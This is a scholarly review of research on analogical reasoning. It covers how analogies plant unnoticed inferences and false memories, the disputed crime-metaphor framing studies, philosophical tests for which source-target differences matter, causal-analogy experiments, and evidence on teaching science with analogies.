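
In one story, a wealthy widow in Amsterdam dies suddenly. In one version, her niece, who lives in the same city, mysteriously books a flight to Naples. In the other, the niece lives in Naples and flies to Amsterdam for the funeral. A later story describes a rich man who died unexpectedly and whose nephew "immediately bought a ticket and flew to Rio de Janeiro". It does not reveal whether the nephew was leaving the scene or going to the funeral.

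About 20 minutes after reading, the students judged whether the later story had stated particular facts, for instance that the nephew had been in the same city as his uncle and left. They answered yes 72.5% of the time if the fact matched the version of the earlier story they had read, and 25% if it matched the other version. Nine in ten had noticed that some of the stories were alike. But when Day and Gentner asked whether they had needed earlier stories to understand later ones, 80% said every story was completely understandable on its own.

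A simpler explanation is that the first story made people think of fleeing, and the idea was still in their minds when they read the second. Brian Ross and Gary Bradshaw had already shown that such loose associations can affect how people interpret a text. To rule out this explanation, Day and Gentner wrote stories in two versions, both of which contained the two competing ideas but in different places. In one version, a scientist in the jungle finds a strange lizard, realises that it belongs to an unknown species, and later takes a job studying the effects of pollution on animals. In the other, he realises that pollution has deformed the lizard, and later takes a job looking for unknown species. The students then read about a marine biologist who finds an odd-looking turtle, but the story doesn't say why the turtle matters.

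Students said they had read the explanation that matched the lizard's role 58% of the time, and the one that matched the scientist's next job 31% of the time. Structure-mapping predicts this, because the turtle corresponds to the lizard and nothing in the turtle story corresponds to the next job. If the ideas had merely lingered, both should have affected what students remembered of the turtle story, and the one from the next job should have had the advantage, since the text repeated it three times.

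The last experiment tested whether people had drawn the conclusion while reading. Day and Gentner added a sentence to the second story that made sense only if, for example, the nephew had run away. Students whose first story had suggested something else took 182 milliseconds per syllable to read it, compared with 137 for the others, a delay of about two seconds over the whole sentence.

So people can draw on a source without intending to, though the conditions here favoured it. The stories resembled each other in setting and characters as well as plot, and research on retrieval shows that this is the best way to bring an earlier story to mind. Readers also had to fill a gap in the later stories, and they had no previous beliefs about the invented characters.

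### Remembering is not believing

Minervino and Oberholzer (2007), in *Falsa memoria de inferencias analógicas*, directly examined whether an analogy changes what people think about its target. Students at the University of Buenos Aires read about Bruno, who is driving slowly through a green light when a bystander accidentally pushes a woman into the road, and he runs her over. Some students then read about Lorenzo, who wrongly thinks that a young man is about to attack him, fires at the pavement to frighten him, and hits him. This text stated that Lorenzo was responsible and should pay compensation. The analogy suggests that Bruno, too, was in charge of a dangerous object and is responsible for the harm it did.

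The first experiment, with 120 students, reproduced the memory error. Those who had read about Lorenzo wrongly recognised 43% of the conclusions about Bruno, compared with 11% for students who had read the same statements in an unrelated story. But the two groups agreed with the conclusions to nearly the same extent, averaging 2.86 and 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who misremembered a conclusion as part of the text did not agree with it significantly more than those who remembered correctly.

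In their second experiment, Minervino and Oberholzer added a group who had to write out the conclusions after reading about Lorenzo. These students knew exactly which statements they had produced themselves.

| What the students did | Conclusions wrongly recognised | Agreement with the conclusions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Read no analogy | 14% | 2.64 |
| Read the analogy | 51% | 2.91 |
| Read the analogy and wrote out its conclusions | 16% | 3.05 |

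Writing the conclusions out almost eliminated the memory error, in which people thought they had read something they hadn't. It did not reduce agreement. Both groups with the analogy agreed significantly more than the group without it, so awareness did not protect people from being persuaded.

The change in opinion was small, at most 0.4 of a point on the five-point scale, and left the average near the middle. It did not appear in the first experiment. Similarly, Blanchette and Dunbar found in 1999 that students' opinions on marijuana or stadiums did not differ significantly between those who had read the comparison and those who had not.

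Minervino and Oberholzer think this is because people have their own grounds for judging who is to blame for a road accident, so they assess the conclusion on its merits wherever they believe it came from. They expect a different result when people know nothing about the target. Someone who has never heard of atoms might accept that electrons circle the nucleus if they think a teacher said so, but suspend judgement if they know it was their own guess. A false memory of having been told would then strongly affect whether they believed it.

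They did not test this idea, but there is some related evidence from consumer research. When digital cameras were new, Page Moreau, Arthur Markman and Donald Lehmann found that people organised information about them differently depending on whether they were compared to a film camera or a scanner. The participants had little experience to check either comparison against.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

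Researchers can use metaphors to test the same idea on public policy, because a metaphor can suggest a source in a single word. In the best-known experiments, people read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. The report called crime either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it, and was otherwise essentially the same, including the statistics. If readers carry over what they know about beasts and viruses, those who read about a beast should want to hunt down and jail criminals, and those who read about a virus should want to find out where the crime comes from and stop it spreading.

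Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, reported that people who read a passage describing crime as a beast were more likely to propose more policing and punishment, while those who read a version describing it as a virus were more likely to propose social reform. This difference was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans. Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them. They usually explained their choice by citing the crime figures, which both groups had seen.

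People in these experiments had to come up with a solution, so the metaphor may only have affected what occurred to them first. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore gave participants a list of solutions and asked for the best one. The metaphor still affected their choices, as much for people who could not remember which metaphor they had read as for those who could.

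Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers doubted these findings and published four follow-up experiments in 2014. The original studies had no version of the report without a metaphor, so they could not show whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had an effect, or how large it was compared with plain language. Steen and his colleagues added such a version. They also removed other figurative phrases from the report that might have influenced readers, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their preferences before as well as after reading.

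They found no difference between the metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more whichever version they read, including the one with no metaphor. Asking for preferences in advance might have encouraged people to stick to their first answers, but this cannot explain the results of the two experiments that did not ask in advance.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments. The shift matters because the test depends on classifying each solution as enforcement or reform, and because a metaphor can hardly make an option more popular if nearly everyone already favours it. They surveyed opinion again in three preliminary studies, revised their materials and ran two new experiments. People who had read about crime as a beast were again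 more likely to choose enforcement.

The reply is reasonable, but if the effect appears only after researchers have matched the answers to current opinion, it is fragile, and a politician who calls crime a beast can't count on it. The same two researchers obtained all the positive results described here, using one topic and much the same report. An independent team that set out to improve the design found no effect.

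Other research on metaphor and persuasion also suggests that the average effect is small. In 2002, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the available experiments comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones. They found a correlation of about 0.07 between the use of metaphor and persuasion, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in people's attitudes. Their analysis predates the crime experiments, and they asked a somewhat different question. Describing crime as a beast or as a virus might move opinions in opposite directions without either metaphor being more persuasive than literal language. Still, their result gives little reason to expect that one metaphor will often outweigh party loyalty.

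### How deep and how lasting

The memory experiments provide stronger evidence than the framing experiments. At least three research groups, using different subjects and two languages, have found that people attribute an analogy's conclusions to a text that did not contain them, and the better-designed studies rule out familiar wording as the cause. The framing experiments are used to support a larger claim, that an analogy changes what people want done, and the evidence for it is weaker. The memory results can't be used to support that claim, because Minervino and Oberholzer's students sometimes made the memory error without being persuaded and were sometimes persuaded without making the error.

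Little is known about how long either effect lasts. Blanchette and Dunbar's students waited a week before writing down what they remembered, the longest interval in these studies. The recognition tests came about 15 to 20 minutes after reading, and people in the crime experiments gave their views in the same session. Memory for where an idea came from usually fades faster than memory for the idea, so confusion about the source could get worse with time. The shift in opinion was only a fraction of a point and might equally have disappeared by the next day.

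Perrott's students found the analogy less convincing when they disliked its conclusion, which suggests that their views still affected their judgment when they stopped to evaluate it. The studies give no good evidence that one analogy can overturn a strongly held belief. An analogy seems to have more influence when people have no settled view, as with a circuit they have never thought about or a stranger's unexplained flight to Rio. Most people's ideas about how they produce a sentence are probably just as unsettled, and regular users of language models encounter that source far more often than the people in these experiments encountered theirs.

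## Which differences count against an analogy

A difference between the source and the target of an analogy counts against a conclusion only if it bears on that conclusion. The two always differ in some way, so anyone who dislikes a conclusion can find a difference to point to. For example, a reservoir is wet and a battery is not, but this does not count against the conclusion that a battery, like a reservoir, stores energy.

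### Similarities, differences and unknowns

The philosopher Mary Hesse worked on this problem in the 1960s, using terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known similarities between source and target, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. New conclusions come from the neutral analogy, because the other similarities are already known or ruled out.

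In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities make up the positive analogy. The planets' different distances from the sun belong to the negative analogy, and life belongs to the neutral one.

Counting the similarities and differences in these lists can mislead. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable, which seems to imply that every difference makes it a little less probable. Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to the claim about resemblances. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third. The same holds for lines of the same length. Swans of the same colour often gather in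 groups, but this gives no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Court decisions show that differences can be just as irrelevant. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to examine the drink. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Lifts and cranes are both very unlike ginger beer, but the courts treated them differently because the manufacturer's duty depended on the victim having no chance to inspect the product.

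Hesse tried to capture this with two conditions on a good analogical argument. In the source, a causal relation must connect the shared facts to the conclusion, and nothing essential to that relation may belong to the negative analogy. Kepler ran into the second condition when he tried to explain why planets move toward and away from the sun. He compared a planet to a boat that a ferryman steers back and forth across a river, with the sun's power as the current. According to Gentner and Markman, he worked on this analogy for decades but was never satisfied, because a planet would apparently have to sense how to steer. This difference counted against the analogy because the boat could not cross the river without being steered, whereas it didn't matter that boats are wooden and planets are not.

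Hesse's causal condition is too strict, however. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to see whether it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction, only that they went together in the fluid, so Hesse's condition would rule out his analogy. It would also rule out analogies in mathematics, which has no causes.

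### Differences that comparison brings out

These philosophers asked which differences matter, while psychologists have studied which ones people notice. An alignable difference is one between things that play the same role in two aligned situations, such as a car's four wheels and a motorcycle's two. A non-alignable difference involves something in one situation that has no counterpart in the other, such as a car's seat belts.

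Gentner and Markman describe a two-year-old who watched ducklings eat. He held his arms to his sides, bent down and up as they did, and announced, "Have no hands!" He had matched the ducklings' way of eating with his own and so noticed what was missing. Few people simply describing a duckling would mention that it has no hands.

Structure-mapping theory predicts, counterintuitively, that if people find differences by aligning two things, they should find them more easily between similar things than between dissimilar ones. Gentner and Markman tested this in 1994 in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*. People had limited time to write one difference for each of as many word pairs as they could. Some pairs were similar, such as hotel and motel, and others had little in common, such as magazine and kitten. People wrote differences for more of the similar pairs, mainly because they listed more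 alignable differences for them. In a 1993 study, the same researchers asked people to list both similarities and differences, and the pairs with more listed similarities also had more alignable differences.

It seems to be easier to say how a hotel differs from a motel than how a magazine differs from a kitten because a hotel and a motel both have rooms, guests and somewhere to park, so people can compare the parking. A magazine and a kitten differ in almost everything, so no particular difference stands out. Eyal Sagi, Gentner and Andrew Lovett found in 2012 that people were quicker to judge *that* two pictures differed when the pictures were dissimilar, but quicker to say *how* they differed when the pictures were similar.

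A close analogy will often make people think of more differences than a poor one. A long list of differences may therefore be a sign that the two situations align well, and it does not show that any of those differences matter.

Some differences do count against an analogy. Kepler compared the sun's motive power with light and explicitly not with odours, because he thought an odour loses some of its substance as it spreads, while light only becomes thinner over a larger area. This difference mattered because he wanted to show that the sun's power weakens with distance without being used up. Odours and light are alike enough to make the difference easy to see.

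### Three checks on a candidate inference

In Gentner's evaluation stage, a person checks that an inference is structurally consistent, that it does not contradict what they know about the target and, if they have a goal, that it is relevant to that goal. An inference can pass the first check and still be false. Gentner and Smith's *Analogical Learning and Reasoning* (2013) mentions a mistaken idea of "curvilinear momentum" that people seem to form by analogy. An object moving in a straight line keeps going straight if nothing acts on it, so they suppose that an object moving in a curve keeps curving. The roles match, so a person has grounds to reject the conclusion only if they know that a ball released from a curved track goes off in a straight line.

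The second check therefore depends on how much the person knows. The third check is separate from truth, since an inference can be correct but useless. Gentner and Kurtz treat factual plausibility and relevance as extra criteria that matter mainly when people are solving problems.

The checks also leave out many ordinary cases, in which a difference makes the conclusion somewhat more or less likely. It can be unexpected which of the two a difference does.

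### How a missing similarity can strengthen an inference

In 2008 Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak gave people descriptions of imaginary animals. The source animal had dry flaky skin, muscular forearms, a weak immune system and blocked oil glands. The first two features tended to produce the blocked glands, and the weak immune system tended to prevent them. The target animal had at least two of the first three features, and people judged either how similar it was to the source or how likely it was to have blocked glands. They rated a target with all three features as the most similar, but thought blocked glands more likely when the target lacked the weak immune system.

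*Inference processes in causal analogies* (Colhoun and Gentner, 2009) reports the same pattern in a replication with 70 students. Half rated similarity and the others rated how likely the effect was. Another 22 students marked which possible conclusions on a list were probably true. The list included the effect itself and causal statements, such as that dry skin tends to produce blocked glands in the target too.

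| Causes present in the target | Similarity (out of 10) | Chance of the effect (out of 100) | Marked the effect as probable | Average for all listed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two producing, one preventing | 7.53 | 74.4 | 65% | 81% |
| Two producing | 6.35 | 89.4 | 86% | 54% |
| One producing, one preventing | 5.01 | 46.1 | 18% | 41% |

This makes sense as causal reasoning, because an animal without the preventive cause has less to stop its glands from becoming blocked. But it conflicts with the idea, built into the existing models of analogy, that an inference gets stronger as the match between source and target improves. Losing a cause that produces the effect weakens the conclusion, while losing one that prevents it strengthens the conclusion. A program that looks only at form cannot tell these cases apart, because "produces" and "prevents" are relations of the same form.

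Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, proposed that people use the mapping to build a causal model of the target and then reason with that model. Suppose that the two producing causes would each bring about the effect with probabilities g₁ and g₂, and that the preventive cause stops it with probability p. If the causes act independently, the probability of the effect is

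[1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] × (1 − p)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one producing cause works, and the last factor is the chance that the preventive cause fails. If g₁ and g₂ are both 0.6 and p is 0.5, the probability of the effect is 0.42 with all three causes, 0.84 without the preventive cause, and 0.30 with one cause of each kind. The students' ratings had the same order. The full theory adds a background cause and averages over all possible strengths, because people can't learn from one example how strong each cause is.

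Gentner and her colleagues replied that structure-mapping was never meant to do this last calculation. They argued that the mapping transfers the causal relations to the target, and people then reason about the target as they would about any causal system. To show that this is enough, Colhoun and Gentner ran the Structure-Mapping Engine on the animals and, using its output, divided the support for the producing relations by the support for all the causal relations. If every relation has equal support, this gives 67%, 100% and 50% for the three targets, which is again the right order.

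They also argued that an analogy's strength should include all the conclusions it suggests. The last column of the table rises and falls with similarity, but this may be due to how they made the list of conclusions. For the target without a weak immune system, two of the five conclusions were about the immune system, and almost nobody marked them. For the three conclusions on both lists that were not about the immune system, the average was 85% for this target and 81% for the one with all three causes. The first part of the reply, about the division of labour, is more convincing.

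Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, looked for evidence that people carry over more than individual causes from the source to the target. In their first experiment, the effect always occurred in the source, and the target always had one producing and one preventive cause. The 32 students rated the likelihood of the effect in the target at 62 out of 100 on average when the source had an additional preventive cause, and at 47 when it had an additional producing cause. If one producing cause overcame two preventive ones in the source, it should easily overcome one in the target. Myers and Gentner conclude that people carried over this relation of relative strength. People might instead have raised their estimate simply because one of the source's preventive causes was missing from the target, but Myers and Gentner consider this explanation less economical.

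Both sides now agree that the mapping supplies the causal relations and that causal reasoning then determines how likely the effect is. They disagree about whether that reasoning belongs in a theory of analogy. This matters little for judging differences, because on either account the importance of a missing feature depends on what it does in the source.

Whether a difference counts against an analogy also depends on whether people can still work out which things correspond. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, had 45 students read about two types of an invented liver disease in rats. In both types, a hormone and an enzyme caused the disease, and an antibody blocked one of them. In one version of the materials, the antibody blocked the enzyme in type A and the hormone in type B. The students then judged which type human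 patients were likely to have.

When patients' reports named the substances, as in "hormone A", the students put the probability of the matching disease at 74% with the antibody and 92% without it. Removing the preventive cause strengthened the inference, as it had with the animals. When reports mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", the antibody was the only clue to the type of disease, and the estimates were 67% with it and 41% without it. Its absence still made disease more likely, but the students could no longer tell which disease to expect.

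Whether a difference strengthens or weakens an inference can also depend on the direction of reasoning. Suppose the target shows the effect and has one of the two producing causes, and we want to know whether the other also contributed. If a preventive cause is present, the first producing cause may not have been enough alone, so the second probably contributed. Removing the preventive cause weakens this inference, although it strengthens a prediction that the effect will occur. Holyoak and colleagues' theory predicts both patterns, and their experiments supported it.

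### Bartha's test and Hume's house

The philosopher Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good analogical argument must include a clear relationship that can generalise. The arguer has to explain how the shared facts are linked to the conclusion in the source. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, so the source and target must not have a critical difference in the link itself. Unlike Hesse, Bartha does not require the link to be causal. It may be a mathematical dependence or a reliable correlation like Franklin's.

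His test helps to clarify a famous criticism in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). The character Cleanthes argues that the parts of the world fit together like those of a machine, so something like a human mind must have designed the world. Philo replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have experience of houses and their builders. He says the universe does not resemble a house closely enough for us to infer a designer with the same certainty.

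Philo supports this with the general principle that the evidence diminishes "[w]herever you depart, in the least, from the similarity of the cases". He says that the circulation of blood in some people makes us sure that it circulates in others. Its circulation in frogs and fishes gives a strong presumption that it circulates in people, but only a weak one that sap circulates in plants.

The principle is too strong if taken literally. The judges who extended the ginger beer decision to a lift applied it to very different facts. Cleanthes compares the universe to a house, and the universe's greater size and lack of a front door are no objection to his argument.

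Philo's other points do much better under Bartha's test. The link in the source is that the parts of a house suit its purpose because someone planned them and put them there. Two differences affect this link:

- People have seen houses being built, but nobody has seen the making of a world. Whether a similar link holds there is unknown, so it belongs to Hesse's neutral analogy.
- The world contains plants and animals whose parts also suit their purposes, and these grow from seeds and eggs with no builder in sight. Philo says that the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than a watch or a loom. Within the target, then, the feature that Cleanthes wants to explain regularly appears without the kind of cause he infers.

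Cleanthes could answer that a designer made the first seeds as well. But this assumes the conclusion he set out to support, so the analogy adds nothing to his argument. Given the differences, the universe's resemblance to a house gives little reason to believe that it had a designer, though the differences do not show that it had none.

A difference in how the source and the target produce a result does not always defeat an argument from analogy, because something else in the target may produce the same result. Charles Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals. A breeder chooses which animals will reproduce, and nobody makes this choice in the wild. But breeding changes animals because some leave more offspring than others and the offspring inherit their features, and Darwin argued that the struggle for existence has the same result. He wrote that the analogy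 made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". Some scholars dispute that he was arguing from analogy at all.

Darwin's modest claim also shows that the same difference can weaken a bold conclusion more than a cautious one. Reid said only that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets were inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing accepted this as suggestive because the conclusion was so weak, while Mill seems to have rejected it because so little was known about the planets.

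### A rule for weighing a difference

The examples suggest a way to test any particular difference. The person first states the conclusion and the link that leads to it in the source. They then imagine changing the source in one respect, so that it matches the target there, and consider whether the conclusion would still follow. There are four possible results:

- The difference *blocks* the inference if the conclusion would no longer follow, and nothing else in the target does the job of the missing part.
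- It *weakens* the inference if the conclusion would be less likely than before. This happens when the target lacks one of several producing causes or has an extra preventive one.
- It leaves the inference *untouched* if the conclusion would be just as likely.
- It *strengthens* the inference if the conclusion would be more likely, as when the target lacks a preventive cause or has an extra producing one.

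In the earlier comparison of heat with water, for example, water runs out of a punctured vessel, so a house with a gap in its wall should lose heat and cool down.

| Difference in the house | The same change in the vessel | Effect on "the house will cool down" |
|---|---|---|
| Heat is invisible | The water is perfectly clear | Untouched |
| It is as warm outside as inside | The vessel stands in a pond, with water equally high on both sides | Blocked |
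| A small heater is on | A tap drips into the vessel | Weakened |
| Heat also passes through solid walls | The sides of the vessel are porous | Strengthened |

Whether a difference counts against an analogy depends on the conclusion being drawn. Someone might also infer that closing the gap will stop the heat loss, as plugging the hole stops the leak. That inference fails because heat passes through solid walls, even though the same fact strengthened the other conclusion. Asking whether heat is "really" like water therefore settles very little.

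A person who applies the rule but misunderstands vessels will get the wrong answer, just as people with mistaken ideas about water went wrong about electric circuits. If several differences interact, the person has to imagine them together. For example, a heater that would only slow the cooling of a draughty house might keep a well-insulated one warm. The person also can't apply the rule until they know which things correspond, as with Lee and Holyoak's unnamed hormones.

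The philosopher John Norton argues that no formal rule can justify an analogical inference, and that each one depends on particular facts about the target. He is right about the table, where the inference depends entirely on facts about heat and walls. The rule only helps people identify which facts to look for.

How easily someone notices a difference doesn't affect which of the four results it produces. The first difference that comes to mind between heat and water is probably that heat is invisible, and this has no effect on the conclusion. Someone comparing a house with a vessel may not think of the outside temperature, since it is not part of the house, yet it can block the inference completely. Everyone can see that people have bodies and language models do not, but whether this matters depends on what someone infers from the comparison.

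Extra causes in the target are especially easy to miss because they often have no counterpart in the source. When Myers and Gentner replaced a preventive cause that students knew from the source with an unfamiliar one, the average rating of the effect fell from 62 to 49. The students took the new cause into account because the description listed it. Outside the laboratory, a person has to already know about such a cause or look for it.

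## Teaching experiments on preventing wrong inferences

When a teacher explains blood flow by comparing arteries to water pipes, the students know about pipes but depend on the teacher for nearly everything about arteries, so they can't yet check the comparison. Most of the direct evidence on how to stop false inferences comes from science and medical lessons like this one.

### Errors among medical students

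Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, describe errors that medical students made on open-ended questions about the heart, the circulation and the muscles. The students had already taken courses on these subjects. Spiro and his colleagues sort the errors into eight kinds and trace each to an analogy.

Some of the errors come from comparing the circulation to household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, flow is opposed mainly by resistance, which depends mostly on the width of the pipe. In the circulation, flow is also opposed because the heart has to accelerate a mass of blood at every beat and because the vessels stretch. Even after a full explanation, students tended to reason as if the circulation were plumbing. They thought that stretchiness matters because a stretchy vessel can change its width, and therefore its resistance.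 Some confused the density of blood, which affects how hard it is to accelerate, with its viscosity, which affects resistance.

The students knew that blood vessels, unlike pipes, are not rigid, but they had not worked out what follows from this difference. Just reminding them of it would probably have helped little.

Another error concerns heart failure. A single muscle fibre pulls harder as it lengthens, up to a point, and then pulls more weakly. The heart's output also rises as more blood fills it, then levels off. The two graphs look alike until the heart's levels off, and many students assume that it must eventually fall too. They conclude that a heart fails because blood has overstretched it, and some compare it to a saggy balloon. In a living heart, the fibres never reach the length at which they would weaken. The heart fails because the processes that activate its muscle break down,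 and it enlarges as a result. Spiro and his colleagues found the same mistake among physicians and in textbooks.

In structure-mapping terms, this is a good analogy with a false conclusion. Volume corresponds to length, output corresponds to tension, and the overstretching completes a causal system. Spiro and his colleagues think the fit itself discourages doubt, because the similar quantities make the similar curves look meaningful, and vice versa.

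Their paper analyzes cases and does not report an experiment. The examples came from interviews about other questions, where analogies happened to come up, and nobody compared these students with others who had learned the same material without the analogy. The correct accounts are difficult, so some students might have made mistakes anyway. The paper's most discouraging claim, that such errors arise even when teachers and textbooks stress an analogy's limits, rests on the same kind of observation.

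A teacher also can't add a warning to an analogy that the teacher believes, or doesn't know the students are using. Students often compared the heart to a single fibre without any prompting, and some teachers shared the misconception. Other students drew an analogy from the everyday meaning of "compliance", the technical term for the stretchiness of a vessel. They pictured vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying orders from the nerves.

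### Adding another analogy

Spiro and his colleagues recommend explaining how an analogy fails, but they doubt that even detailed warnings are enough. Their main remedy is to add other analogies, each chosen to correct an error or omission in an earlier one.

Spiro and his colleagues illustrate this with muscle. A muscle fibre shortens because tiny arms reach from one filament to the next, grip it, pull it toward the middle and let go. Medical students often learn this by comparing the arms to the oars of a rowing crew. The table shows the sequence of analogies they built from this one.

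| Analogy | What it gets right | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms move back and forth against a resistance | Everyone rows in unison, and nothing moves toward the middle |
| Two crews in one boat, facing each other | The arms pull toward the middle | Oars slip through water instead of gripping something |
| A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together | The parts keep their own length, and the shortening has a limit | It has no separate arms |
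| Chinese finger cuffs, a woven tube that tightens when pulled | The covering gets thinner as it stretches and limits the lengthening | It has nothing corresponding to the inside of the fibre |
| A galley whose coxswain calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms work on each stroke | It doesn't show how the arms get their energy |

The learner replaces the single crew with the two crews but keeps the other analogies, combining them in one mental picture and focusing on whichever suits the question. When Spiro and his colleagues wrote this, they had used the method informally and thought it worked, but had not finished any formal experiment on it.

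Later studies give the idea some support. Clement (2013), in *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change*, reviews research on science teaching. (This is John Clement, who studies how people learn physics, not the Clement who wrote the Tams stories with Gentner.) He describes a 2005 study in which Chiu and Lin found that several analogies worked better than one if they dealt with different aspects of the target, but not if they were similar. In 2007, Podolefsky and Finkelstein taught students about electromagnetic waves. Students who learned from an abstract graph together with analogies to waves on a string and sound waves gave more sophisticated explanations than those who had only the graph or only the analogies.

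These results fit the principle behind the muscle sequence, that another source is useful when it supplies something the first one lacks. But explanations can improve without false inferences becoming less common, and neither result shows that the extra analogies removed errors the first analogy had caused.

### Counting wrong inferences

In *Instructional Analogies and Conceptual Misrepresentations*, Zook and Di Vesta (1991) counted the wrong inferences made by 193 third-graders, most of whom learned about a new topic through an analogy. They classified each wrong conclusion about the target by what the child had carried over from the source: a surface feature, a relation irrelevant to the lesson, or a relation from a part of the source that works differently from the target. If a battery were compared with a reservoir, for example, concluding that rain refills the battery would be an error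 of the last kind.

The experiment varied how much the children knew about the principles behind three things: the part of the source the lesson was meant to use, the conflicting part of the source, and the target. Each principle was either explicit or implicit, which gave eight versions. A control group learned without the analogy.

Children who learned by analogy drew more wrong conclusions from irrelevant relations and surface features than children who did not know about the analogy. They drew fewer wrong conclusions from the conflicting part of the source when the principles of both that part and the target were explicit. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing the effect of stating an analogy's limits. It suggests that children need to know both how the source misleads and how the target works. The reported benefit is limited to errors from the conflicting part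 of the source.

The comparison with the control group needs some care, because children who have never met the source will almost always make fewer errors that match it, since they can do so only by coincidence. But they may have had other wrong ideas about the topic.

Zook (1993), in *Effects of Instructional and Learner Variables on Children's Analogically Based Misrepresentations*, studied 96 third- and sixth-graders and a control group of 17 other children. All the groups who learned from the analogy carried over unwanted material, including literal features of objects. Zook also varied whether the context given for the analogy was general or specific. A specific context reduced the number of irrelevant relations that children with low verbal ability carried over, but increased it for children with high verbal ability. Zook concluded that neither structure-mapping theory nor goal-based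 accounts fully explain how young learners use an analogy.

Zook and Maier's *Systematic Analysis of Variables That Contribute to the Formation of Analogical Misconceptions* (1994) reports two experiments in which middle-school students read an analogy and answered questions about facts and inferences in the target. In the first, students drew fewer inappropriate inferences when the analogy came with a specific context. Girls drew fewer than boys, and students with high verbal ability drew fewer than other students. In the second, students drew fewer when they had worked out an appropriate general pattern for themselves, and when the analogy included information that contradicted their expectations about gender roles, perhaps because the unexpected information made them read more carefully.

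Neither of these later studies tested the effect of stating the analogy's limits. They show that the number of false inferences depends on the learner and on how the lesson presents the analogy. Together, the three studies make it unlikely that children simply ignore the irrelevant parts of a source, as structure-mapping theory might suggest if read as a description of what novices do.

*Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science* (2019) reports contrary evidence. Participants ranging from third-graders to college students read a science text either with or without an analogy. Few learned the correct scientific explanation, but those who read the analogy improved their explanations more, remembered more of the text and included fewer invalid inferences when they recalled it. The paper concludes that teachers can use analogies "without reservation".

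That goes too far, because the result concerns invalid inferences in people's recall of a text, whereas Zook's students had to draw conclusions about the target. Someone could recall a text accurately and still extend the analogy wrongly when asked a new question. The two sets of results are compatible if an analogy lowers the total number of errors but adds a few that nobody would make without it.

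### Teaching-With-Analogies

Shawn Glynn, who studies how people learn science from texts, introduced a procedure in 1991 that makes stating an analogy's limits a regular part of the lesson. The six steps below follow the *Science Teaching Series*, a guide from California State University, Northridge. The example compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen and comes from Gray and Holyoak (2021), who used it for a different set of teaching principles.

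1. The teacher introduces the target. Cells make proteins.
2. The teacher reviews the source, in this case what happens in a restaurant kitchen.
3. The class identifies the relevant features of both. The kitchen has cooks, recipes and dishes. The cell has ribosomes (the structures that build proteins), genetic instructions and proteins.
4. The class matches them. A ribosome builds a protein from instructions as a cook makes a dish from a recipe.
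5. The teacher indicates where the analogy breaks down. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, and nothing in the kitchen captures the complex processes that control which genes a cell uses.
6. The class draws conclusions, for instance that a mistake in the instructions can produce a faulty protein.

Step 5 does not tell the teacher which differences to mention. By the rule for weighing differences, that depends on the conclusions students are likely to draw. If the lesson is about how a cell builds a protein, it doesn't matter that kitchens can't divide. The analogy also leaves out the control of genes, which matters a great deal if students go on to ask why a nerve cell and a skin cell make different proteins from the same genes.

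There is reasonable evidence that careful matching helps. In *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text* (2004), trainee teachers read about three scientific concepts in texts with no analogy, a simple one or an elaborate one. The elaborate analogies used words and pictures to make the similarities explicit, and they improved the trainees' knowledge and their attitudes to science. This supports the fourth step of Glynn's procedure but provides little evidence about the fifth, because the elaborate analogies spelled out similarities and not differences.

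The evidence on the fifth step is less favourable. Clement reports that Else and colleagues found in 2008 that students may still make false inferences when the teacher follows the whole procedure, including explaining the analogy's limits. But students also seem to do badly when left to work out the limits alone. Harrison and Treagust studied analogies in lessons for eighth- to tenth-graders in 1996 and found that many students thought atoms were alive and divided like cells. They blamed analogies that students had been left to interpret for themselves.

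### Bridging from a spring to a table

Clement developed a different method for students who already have a wrong idea. Physicists hold that a table pushes up on a book resting on it, but many students think the table is merely in the way. They agree that a spring pushes back against a hand pressing down on it. A physicist would say the table does the same, because it bends slightly under the book, but students who hear this comparison often don't accept that a table is like a spring.

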